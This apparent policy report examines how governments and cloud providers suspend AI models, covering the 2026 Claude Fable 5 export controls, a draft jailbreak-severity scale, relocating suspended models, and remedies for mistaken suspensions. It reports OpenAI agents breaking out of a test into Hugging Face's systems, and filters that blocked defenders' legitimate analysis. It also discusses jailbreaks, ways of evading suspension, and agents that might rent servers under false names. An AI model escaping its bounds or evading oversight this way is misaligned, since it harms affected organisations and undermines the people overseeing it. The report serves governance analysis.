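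Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers another possible defense. Rival developers can train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because export rules already let companies give foreign nationals in the United States a finished program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

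Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised similar doubts on June 18. They asked Lutnick what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (Members of Congress, 2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 act. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

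The department lifted the controls a week after an Anthropic customer sued, apparently before any court had ruled on them. The government can therefore still argue that it has the power to impose such controls, and another developer would face the same uncertainty.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by June 16. The first concession came on June 26, when Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could check a short list of organizations that run critical infrastructure. It could not check Fable 5's users, so it wanted better safeguards for that model instead.

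On June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

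When the classifier blocks a request, Fable tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the fix may have made little difference to what an attacker could learn. The classifier also blocks ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Within days, users were complaining that Fable had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

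Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones, and it calls these requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous ability, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within the safety margin, while the government treated it as a breach of the defenses themselves.

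### A scale for jailbreaks

Nobody had an agreed way to settle that disagreement. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Their proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker or widely available tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
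| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for capability gain. It might score high for ease of weaponization, since asking a model to fix code takes little skill. The overall result would then depend on how the scores are combined, and Anthropic gave no formula when it announced the proposal.

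Adding the scores for each criterion could be misleading. Suppose each criterion is worth up to 10 points. A well-known trick that reveals nothing new might score 0, 2, 10 and 10, totaling 22. A secret technique that helps experts attack many kinds of system, but takes weeks of work, might score 10, 8, 1 and 1, totaling 20. The second is clearly more worrying if a hostile government has it. A sensible formula would give a low total to any jailbreak that adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do.

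Even a good formula wouldn't have ended the June dispute by itself, because the two sides disagreed about the capability gain, but they could have used it to decide which test to run. The scale could also help cloud providers, which would otherwise have to rely on either the developer's or the government's judgment of how serious a jailbreak is.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it doesn't promise to suspend the model. It has also set up a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

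### Allies discovered that they could be cut off

The order surprised America's allies, whose citizens lost access along with everyone else. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI had become infrastructure as essential as electricity, and that others could cut it off if they controlled it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the episode a "wake-up call". Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn. Martindale (2026) reports in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that Canadian leaders were also alarmed.

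Many of these politicians already wanted their countries to build more of their own AI, and the shutdown gave them an example to cite. At the G7 summit in France on June 17, with President Trump present, Amodei urged leaders not to split AI regulation into separate systems.

Using a data center in Europe would not have protected European customers. Before the suspension, Classmethod had found Fable 5 in two Bedrock regions, Virginia and Stockholm, and AWS's notice covered both. A Swedish company could have stored and processed all its data in Sweden and still lost the model because of the US government's letter to the developer in San Francisco.

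## Can a suspended model run somewhere else?

Fable 5 disappeared from every major cloud in June 2026 because its developer complied with the government's order. A cloud provider acting alone can suspend a model only on its own cloud. If the developer or the customer wants to run the model elsewhere, the delay depends mostly on who has the weights and how many chips the model needs. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

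| What a provider suspends | Who has the weights | What moving takes | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model on one cloud | The developer and its other hosts | An account on another cloud, some testing and perhaps a legal review | Minutes to weeks |
| An open-weight model on eight rented GPUs | Anyone who downloads them | Another server, one engineer and about $16,000 to $63,000 a month | Hours to days |
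| A developer's rented cluster of 100,000 GPUs | The developer | A large team and roughly $200 million a month | Days for the most important work, months for the rest |
| A model in the developer's own data center | The developer | Nothing, because no cloud provider can suspend it | None |

### A closed model on several clouds

The developer of a closed model shares its weights only with the companies that host it. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that OpenAI agreed in October 2026 to sell its models through Google Cloud as well as AWS and Microsoft. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) describes an initial invite-only test of three models that customers could not use in finished products. General availability was due within weeks.

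OpenAI's models now appear on more than one cloud almost immediately after release. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the model on Bedrock and Azure a day after its release, both at OpenAI's own price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If AWS removed GPT-6.2 Astra against OpenAI's wishes, Bedrock's customers could buy the same model from Microsoft at the same price.

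Suppose the insurer had built its claims assistant on that model. If it already had a tested connection to Azure, it could switch in minutes. Otherwise it would need an account, enough quota and possibly Microsoft's approval, since Microsoft first offered GPT-6 Astra through a limited-access program. Its lawyers might also want to review Microsoft's data terms, which could take weeks. An analyst quoted by Fried thinks many Google Cloud customers want OpenAI's models without moving their data. For them, changing clouds would be harder than changing an API key. If all of Bedrock's customers moved at once, the other clouds might run short of chips.

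Gemini is an exception. Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* describes Google as the only hyperscaler that offers all three leading families of closed models, so AWS and Microsoft presumably don't sell Gemini. Google alone could therefore withdraw it from the cloud market, but Google is also its developer.

A suspended customer may not need another cloud account. Willison (2026) summarizes an investigation by Matt Lenhard into "relay" services, mostly in China, that pool access keys from many sources and resell the use of closed models at a discount. Some services exploit free trials or stolen credit cards. Some buyers want to get around geographic restrictions, and a suspended customer could use the same services.

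### An open-weight model on eight GPUs

When a cloud provider suspends a customer running an open-weight model, the customer loses access to the machines but still has the model. One such model is GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights and was released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. Willison called it probably the most powerful text-only open-weight model at the time. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells AI computing, says it runs on a server with eight Nvidia H200s at 8 bits per weight, or on four H200s if the customer compresses the weights to 4 bits.

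At 4 bits, the weights take up about 377 gigabytes (GB), which also fits on eight of the older H100s. The cost of 30 days is easy to work out:

8 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days = 5,760 GPU-hours

5,760 × $2.74 ≈ $15,800

The hourly price comes from an index of transactions reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which also gives a median advertised price of $3.53. Prices for the newer B200 and B300 chips come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

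| Eight of these GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 30 days | Total memory | What should fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, transaction price | $2.74 | $15,800 | 640 GB | GLM-5.2 at 4 bits |
| H100, advertised price | $3.53 | $20,300 | 640 GB | GLM-5.2 at 4 bits |
| B200 | $9.52 | $54,800 | About 1,500 GB | GLM-5.2 at 8 bits |
| B300 | $10.85 | $62,500 | About 2,300 GB | Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, in principle |

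Kimi K3.1 Pro is a newer and much larger model. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights and needs about 1,400 GB of memory even at 4 bits per weight (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). Yotta Labs says its similarly sized predecessor, Kimi K3, needs at least 64 chips spread over several machines. Renting 64 H100s for 30 days would cost about $126,000. Eight B300s have enough memory for the compressed weights, so the 64-chip figure may reflect what it takes to serve many users quickly.

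At its launch in October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a widely used index of AI ability, according to Willison. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. K3.1 Pro did less well in a ranking based on people's real work with AI agents, coming 13th, 问舟 reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Even so, a customer who loses access to a leading closed model can now replace it with something fairly close.

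Moving an open-weight model takes little time. The GLM-5.2 files are about 1,500 GB, which takes about 20 minutes to download at 10 gigabits a second, or a little over three hours at 1 gigabit. Starting a model takes only a few commands, like those listed on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, but running it well across several machines takes more skill.

If a provider stopped the extortion gang's server at noon, the gang could be working again that evening, provided it had an account elsewhere. Finding a free server or passing an identity check might take a few days. The gang would lose more time if it had retrained the model and left the only copy in the suspended account.

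A developer has more influence before it publishes the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking data before the release. Someone could try to train those skills back into the model, but that would be expensive at its size.

### Who else would host it?

The price survey of H100s covered 34 providers, so the gang would have plenty of companies to try. It might not even need to rent GPUs, because other companies may already host the model. Willison reports that on the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, seven hosts already offered it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' machines. Most charged the same as Moonshot.

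Kimi K3's license gives Moonshot some control over large hosts. A company that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. Moonshot could therefore refuse a hyperscaler, but a smaller host doesn't need its permission. GLM-5.2's MIT license has no such condition.

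Little public evidence shows how specialist GPU clouds screen their customers or how often they suspend them. Their contracts usually ban hacking and other crimes, much as the hyperscalers' do, but none appears to publish regular figures on enforcement. The largest have big corporate customers and reputations to protect. A small company may have nobody whose job is to investigate abuse, and $15,800 a month matters more to it than to AWS. Some marketplaces let individuals rent out their own GPUs, so the host may not be a company.

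A small host with 50 customers may know each of them better than AWS knows a customer who signed up online. But the gang needs only one careless host out of dozens, and a provider that suspends the gang has no routine way to warn the other hosts.

### A developer with its own data centers

A cloud provider can't suspend a model that runs on someone else's machines. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, Meta has its own data centers, and xAI has its site in Memphis. A chipmaker could refuse to sell these companies more chips, but it normally can't switch off the ones they already have. Only a government or, in an extreme case, the electricity company could stop such a model against the developer's will.

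It isn't always obvious who controls a site. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at "its Stargate site in Texas", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But OpenAI rents most of its hardware, and Oracle supplies the computers at the best-known Stargate site, in Abilene. A supplier like Oracle could stop the machines, though at great cost to itself.

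OpenAI would then have to find other chips. At the H100 transaction price, renting 100,000 GPUs for 30 days would cost about $197 million, but hardly anyone has that many to spare. Building a replacement cluster would be slower than renting. xAI took about four months to get its first 100,000 GPUs running in Memphis in 2024, and most projects of that size take much longer.

Users might notice a suspension less than these figures suggest. A developer that rents from several clouds could pause its training runs and use those chips to serve customers instead, perhaps within days. It has the weights and engineers who know how to run them, though it might have to adapt its software to a different kind of chip. A suspension by one provider could therefore delay the developer's next model by months with little interruption to its current one.

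### Where the GPUs are, and whose laws apply

Moving a model to another country may also put it under a different government. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) counted 187 cloud regions (clusters of connected data centers) run by three American and three Chinese hyperscalers in 39 countries in October 2023. Of these regions, 101 offered Nvidia GPUs suited to AI. The EU row below adds up the paper's figures for individual countries.

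| Location | Regions with GPUs | With A100s (2020) | With H100s (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| China | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| European Union | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Everywhere else | 43 | 13 | 0 |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues use the term "Compute North" for countries with the chips needed for training. "Compute South" countries have older chips that are more useful for running models, and "Compute Desert" countries have no public cloud GPUs. Most countries had no cloud region of any kind.

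The census shows where customers could rent GPUs, but not how many were available. It also leaves out smaller clouds, private data centers and Google's own AI chips. The experts interviewed for the study expected American regions to have more GPUs of any given type, so GPUs were probably more concentrated in America than the census shows. The figures are three years old, and H100s are now much easier to find.

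A government can enforce its rules most easily on machines in its own territory. The United Kingdom had two of the 101 cloud regions with GPUs, so if a minister ordered data centers there to stop running a model, British users could probably reach it in Ireland or the Netherlands. The order would still matter for work that had to be done in Britain, such as processing confidential medical records.

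The United States has more reach because it also has authority over the three largest cloud companies, wherever their machines are. An American order would have much less effect on an Alibaba data center in China. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that other countries may contest laws that apply across borders, as happened when Microsoft applied European sanctions to Nayara in India.

### Have open-weight models made the cloud less important?

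Ansari cites a warning that restricting open-weight models without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Ansari also cites a stronger argument that efficient open-weight models have made controls on computing power partly obsolete.

Small models are the best evidence for this view. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index mentioned earlier, one point below GLM-5.2, which has about 28 times as many weights. Willison considers 27 billion weights an excellent size for a good laptop. Models with similar scores on a general index can still differ on the hardest tasks, but a model like this could write convincing threats, and no cloud provider could suspend it if it ran on a laptop.

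The GLM models are also improving at hacking. In tests by Anthropic, quoted by Willison, GLM-5.2 never took full control of a program's execution, while GLM-5.3 did so in 4% of attempts, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview.

Extra computing can narrow the gap further. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They warn that criminals may therefore turn to open-weight models instead of jailbreaking closed ones.

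The usual reply is that large-scale use of a model still requires a large host. Willison's computer ran an earlier Qwen model of the same size at about 26 tokens a second, enough for roughly 15,000 messages a day at 150 tokens each. The gang would need about 78 such computers to match its rented server. Using extra tokens to imitate a better model also costs money. If GLM-5.2 needed 2.5 times as many tokens per answer, the gang would spend about $39,500 a month on H100s instead of $15,800 for the same number of answers.

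But a large enough provider may not have to be a hyperscaler. A chatbot with a million daily users, each receiving 10,000 tokens a day, would generate 10 billion tokens a day. One server generating 2,000 tokens a second can produce about 173 million a day, so the chatbot would need 58 servers. Their 464 GPUs would cost about $915,000 a month. The chatbot would need more servers at busy times, but a medium-sized GPU cloud could probably supply them.

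The reply is therefore strongest for the leading developers, which use hundreds of thousands of chips and can rent them from only a few companies. It also works reasonably well for popular services, because a host will almost certainly notice them and an interruption drives users away. It fails when a few good answers from a model are enough to cause harm. A hyperscaler can still make someone seeking those answers find another host, and perhaps accept a weaker model, but the delay may be only a few hours.

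AI agents might also rent computing for themselves. In RepliBench, a set of tests reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, AI models could set up servers at a cloud provider but struggled to pass identity checks. Models have become much more capable since then. There appears to be no well-documented case of a model renting servers on its own initiative to keep itself running, but businesses already let agents manage their cloud accounts. The provider can still suspend those businesses. An agent that opened accounts with several hosts under false names would be harder to stop.

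## How much harm do mistaken suspensions do, and how could they be reduced?

Customers who expect a suspension can keep copies of their data and an account with another host, but honest customers seldom expect one. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended the main account of Railway, a company that runs other businesses' software, and Railway's whole platform went down. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Railway had more than three million users and around 10 million services, APIs and databases.

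The fullest description comes from two Railway employees, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*. They write that Google incorrectly suspended Railway's account in an automated action that affected many customers, and that nobody contacted Railway first.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:19 | Staff discover that Google has suspended the account |
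| 22:29 | Google restores access, but Railway's machines there are still off |
| 22:35 | Railway's servers outside Google Cloud start to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All the disks work again |
| 01:38 | Railway's network carries traffic again |
| 04:00 | Customers can use the dashboard and API again |
| 06:14 | Railway moves from repair to monitoring |

Google reversed its mistaken suspension of Railway's account within 19 minutes of the first alert, but the outage lasted about eight hours because disks, machines and networks each had to recover separately. Railway's own servers and those it rented from AWS kept running, but the software that directed traffic to them was on Google Cloud. Customers also couldn't access their database backups, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

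Google gave no public explanation at the time. TechRadar reported, without naming its source, that Google had found a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Railway says it got no warning. A hosting company is vulnerable to this kind of mistake because its account combines the activity of millions of its own users, a few of whom may well be mining.

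The error may hurt Google mainly through lost business. Railway was spending about $2 million a month with Google Cloud, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again* (2026), and now plans to use it only as a backup. The error also hurt Railway, since at least one of its customers moved to Azure in a hurry.

Google had promised to prevent such accidents eight years earlier, after it suspended a customer that monitored hundreds of wind turbines. In that 2018 case, Google told the customer to verify the cardholder's identity within three days or lose the project. Tech Monitor reports that Google apologized and said the deadline should have been 30 days. Google also promised to stop automatically suspending established customers who had set up offline payment, to give others with a good payment history five days' notice, and to have a second person review the remaining cases. Railway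 had been a customer for years, so either Google had dropped those rules or they didn't cover a sweep like the one that suspended Railway.

### Why most alarms are false

Google hasn't said how many of the accounts it suspended that day were innocent. But whole accounts present the same problem as the single requests discussed earlier: when abuse is rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which ten are doing serious harm. Its test catches 99% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

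10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 harmful accounts flagged

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 innocent accounts flagged

About 99% of the flagged accounts are innocent. Suspending them all automatically would do more good than harm only if a harmful account left running did, on average, at least 100 times as much damage as a mistaken suspension. An attack on a power grid would easily meet that condition, but cryptocurrency mining probably wouldn't, especially if one of the thousand mistaken suspensions was as damaging as Railway's.

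A second check greatly reduces mistaken suspensions if it is independent of the first. A test with the same accuracy, applied only to the 1,010 flagged accounts, would leave about ten harmful accounts and one innocent one. In practice, two checks often share a weakness. If both look for mining software, both will flag a hosting company whose users are mining. A person who asks what the company does is more likely to notice the mistake. At an hour per account, reviewing all 1,010 would take one employee about 25 weeks, which a hyperscaler can afford.

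Providers can also limit automatic suspension to the accounts most likely to be harmful. *Project repeatedly suspended* (Nash, 2019), a forum reply apparently written on Google's behalf, explains that new accounts are more likely to be suspended because most violations involve them. If all ten harmful accounts were among the newest 100,000, suspending automatically only within that group would cut false alarms from 1,000 to 100. Criminals could get around this by opening accounts early or stealing old ones.

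### What breaks when a model stops

A power failure in Google Cloud's London region in October 2026 gives some idea of how far a cloud outage can spread. It lasted almost eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026). The financial company Revolut listed 27 partly unavailable services in Singapore, and the banks Lloyds and HSBC reported that customers in Britain were having trouble with access, though the power failure may not have caused all of these problems. Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) advised customers to move to another location if possible. A suspended customer can't, because it is locked out of every location at once.

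Losing a model is easier to recover from than losing an account, because the customer still has its data. But the replacement model may behave differently. If AWS withdrew the model behind the insurer's claims assistant, the insurer could send the same prompts to another model within minutes, then spend weeks finding out which claims the new model had handled badly. An AI agent is harder to replace in the middle of a task. If the agent had copied half of the insurer's records to a new system when its model stopped, employees would have to work out which records had been copied.

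Engineers have long dealt with machines that are dangerous to stop suddenly. Perez gives the example of process plants, which must be shut down in a set sequence, and notes that even an escalator can injure riders if someone presses the emergency button without cause. None of the forty AI laws, standards and policies in Perez's survey specifies what a safe halt requires.

A mistaken block can also hurt people who are trying to stop an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the staff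 finished the work with another model, GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own systems.

### Should infrastructure companies judge their customers?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, has argued for years that companies that provide the internet's underlying infrastructure shouldn't police what their customers publish, even if they rarely make mistakes. A host often can't remove a single post, so it takes down the whole site. Its managers answer to shareholders rather than voters, and the customer may have nowhere to appeal. The EFF also warns that giving in to one demand will bring many more. In 2022 it and dozens of other groups repeated these arguments in a joint campaign called Protect the Stack.

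Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks, has made a similar case from experience. In 2017 it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said publicly that nobody should have the power to make such a decision alone. It dropped the message board 8chan in 2019 after a mass shooting. In August 2022, Prince and his colleague Alissa Starzak wrote that these two decisions had led to a sharp rise in demands from authoritarian governments to cut off human rights organizations, and that some of these governments quoted Cloudflare's own reasoning.

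Days later, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organized harassment campaigns, because it believed lives were in immediate danger and the police were moving too slowly. Critics had been saying for weeks that neutrality also harms people, in this case those the forum was harassing. A company that runs a large network for long will probably meet a case that seems to justify an exception to neutrality.

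The neutrality argument is also weaker for some kinds of AI hosting than for others. Cloudflare compared its security services to a telephone line and accepted more responsibility for content that it hosted itself. A provider that rents out GPUs is somewhat like a telephone company, but AWS is not much like one when it runs a model on Bedrock, because its own machines generate the answers. Free speech is a poor reason to leave a model running if it breaks into other people's computers, since that is an action rather than an expression of opinion.

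Doing nothing can also cause harm. In 340 of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped a harmful AI system, Perez judged that someone had the means to stop it and didn't use them. The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often not intervening was the right decision.

The worry about political pressure is harder to answer. WikiLeaks lost its host soon after a senator complained, and as providers get better at switching off models, they will become more useful to politicians who want one shut down. Heim and colleagues, who favor giving providers a role in enforcement, accept that this role could affect American companies' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. These concerns are a good reason to limit suspensions to serious harms and to make providers explain each one, but they don't justify letting an active attack continue.

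### Eight ways to make suspensions safer

Few of these remedies were designed for AI, and providers have adopted most of them only in part.

| Remedy | Who supports it | Adoption so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded measures | Sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act | Partial, at Google and Anthropic | Some abuse continues |
| Notice and appeal | Digital-rights groups and suspended customers | Partial, at the hyperscalers | Reviewers' time; a warning also helps abusers |
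| Fallback models | Hugging Face | Some customers | Testing, and sometimes spare chips |
| Agreed severity levels | Anthropic and the three hyperscalers | A draft for jailbreaks | Slow negotiations |
| Emergency contacts | Google, in 2018 | Mostly for large customers | Staff on call day and night |
| Joint exercises | The US cybersecurity agency CISA | For AI security incidents, not known for suspensions | Staff time and planned interruptions |
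| Sharing suspensions between clouds | No detailed public proposal known | No routine system known | Antitrust risk and copied mistakes |
| Protection for good-faith action | No detailed public proposal known for AI hosting | In US law on banks and online content | Less reason to be careful |

Graded measures would probably have helped Railway most. When a reseller suspends a customer's billing account, Google blocks new virtual machines but leaves existing ones running. Doing the same to Railway would have limited any mining without taking its customers offline. ConductAtlas reports that since September 2026 Google can also suspend only some of a customer's services if it suspects the customer won't pay. Ansari describes Anthropic's written procedure, which moves from throttling to suspension to termination. Partial measures suit abuse that mostly costs money, but slowing a model down isn't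 enough if it is helping someone attack a hospital.

Notice works badly when it depends on a single email address. *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (Ayer, 2025) describes how a small company that manages website certificates lost access in 2024 and twice in 2025. Google never emailed to announce the first suspension. Its support staff asked Ayer to write from the account's own address, which Google had disabled, and to supply project numbers that were visible only after signing in. After the third suspension, Ayer's complaint reached the front page of a popular technology forum, and Google restored most of the projects shortly afterwards, but it never gave a reason.

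Google's rules provide for an email and an appeal, and Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* allow a project to stay suspended for up to nine months before Google marks it for deletion. But Google usually takes up to two business days to answer an appeal, far longer than Railway's outage lasted. A customer's forum post, *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days with no clear path*, proposes limited administrative access during a suspension, so that the owner of a hacked project can repair it. This would take little work, although Google would have to make sure it was admitting the owner and not the hacker. In Europe, the Digital Services Act already requires hosts to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal or forbidden content.

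Warning customers before a suspension is riskier than offering a fast appeal afterward, because an abuser can use the time to copy the model elsewhere. Contracts already let providers suspend before giving notice in urgent cases, so the most useful change would be a promise to review each automatic suspension within an hour or two.

Fallback models protect customers no matter who makes the mistake. Hugging Face now recommends keeping a vetted model on one's own systems for work that hosted models refuse. Running GLM-5.2 continuously on eight rented H100s would cost about $15,800 a month. The insurer could spend much less by keeping a tested connection to a second hosted model, though that model could be overloaded if many customers switched to it at once.

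The draft jailbreak scale gives companies a common way to describe a flaw, but its severity levels would help only if someone also decided which scores justify a filter, a slowdown or a shutdown. A provider could agree on this with a developer in advance, when neither is under pressure.

Emergency contacts are the cheapest of the eight measures. Railway's staff filed an urgent ticket, reached their account manager directly, and regained access seven minutes after filing, although one of them complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage. Ayer had no account manager to call. The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018) reported that Google planned to offer suspended customers round-the-clock chat and to collect better contact details. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, though a provider with millions of customers would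 need many desks.

An exercise could have exposed Railway's weakness before Google suspended its account. Railway had tested for the failure of several machines, but apparently not for the loss of Google Cloud. Such a test would have had to run for more than 15 minutes, because Railway's other servers stayed reachable for at least that long using saved routing information. CISA held exercises on AI security incidents with technology companies in 2024. In a similar exercise, AWS, Microsoft and Google could together withdraw an imaginary model and then practise restoring it, since Railway found restoring its service much harder than getting its account back.

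Sharing suspensions between clouds would make it harder for the extortion gang to move to a new host, but it would also spread mistakes. If Google had automatically passed Railway's name to AWS, Railway might have lost its hosting there too. Providers could reduce that risk by having a person check the evidence before they share it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

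Legal protection for good-faith suspensions would have precedents in American law, which shields banks that report suspicious transactions and online services that remove material they consider objectionable. It is unclear whether the second rule covers withdrawing an AI model. Providers' standard contracts already limit what a wrongly suspended customer can recover, so further protection might not speed up decisions much and could leave customers like Ayer able to recover even less. Lawmakers could limit the new protection to providers that give reasons and correct their mistakes quickly.

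### Could a mandatory pause reduce mistakes?

Some researchers would rather stop dangerous models before anyone depends on them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of international controls on very large training runs. The options include registers that track chips, limits built into the hardware, and chips that need a renewable license to keep working. No country has adopted the scheme, which would require new hardware and an international agreement.

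Pausing training would interrupt far fewer people than withdrawing a finished model. But a limit on computing power would also halt harmless training runs, since computing power is only an indirect measure of danger, as Al Ramiah and colleagues accept. Licensed chips would add another source of mistakes, because a clerical error in renewing a license could shut down a hospital's machines.

Mandatory powers over models already in use, such as those in the AI Kill Switch Act, would need rules for restarting the models as well as stopping them. Perez found that existing AI laws almost entirely neglect restarting. After the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic and the government had to negotiate each stage of the models' return, which wasn't complete until July 1.
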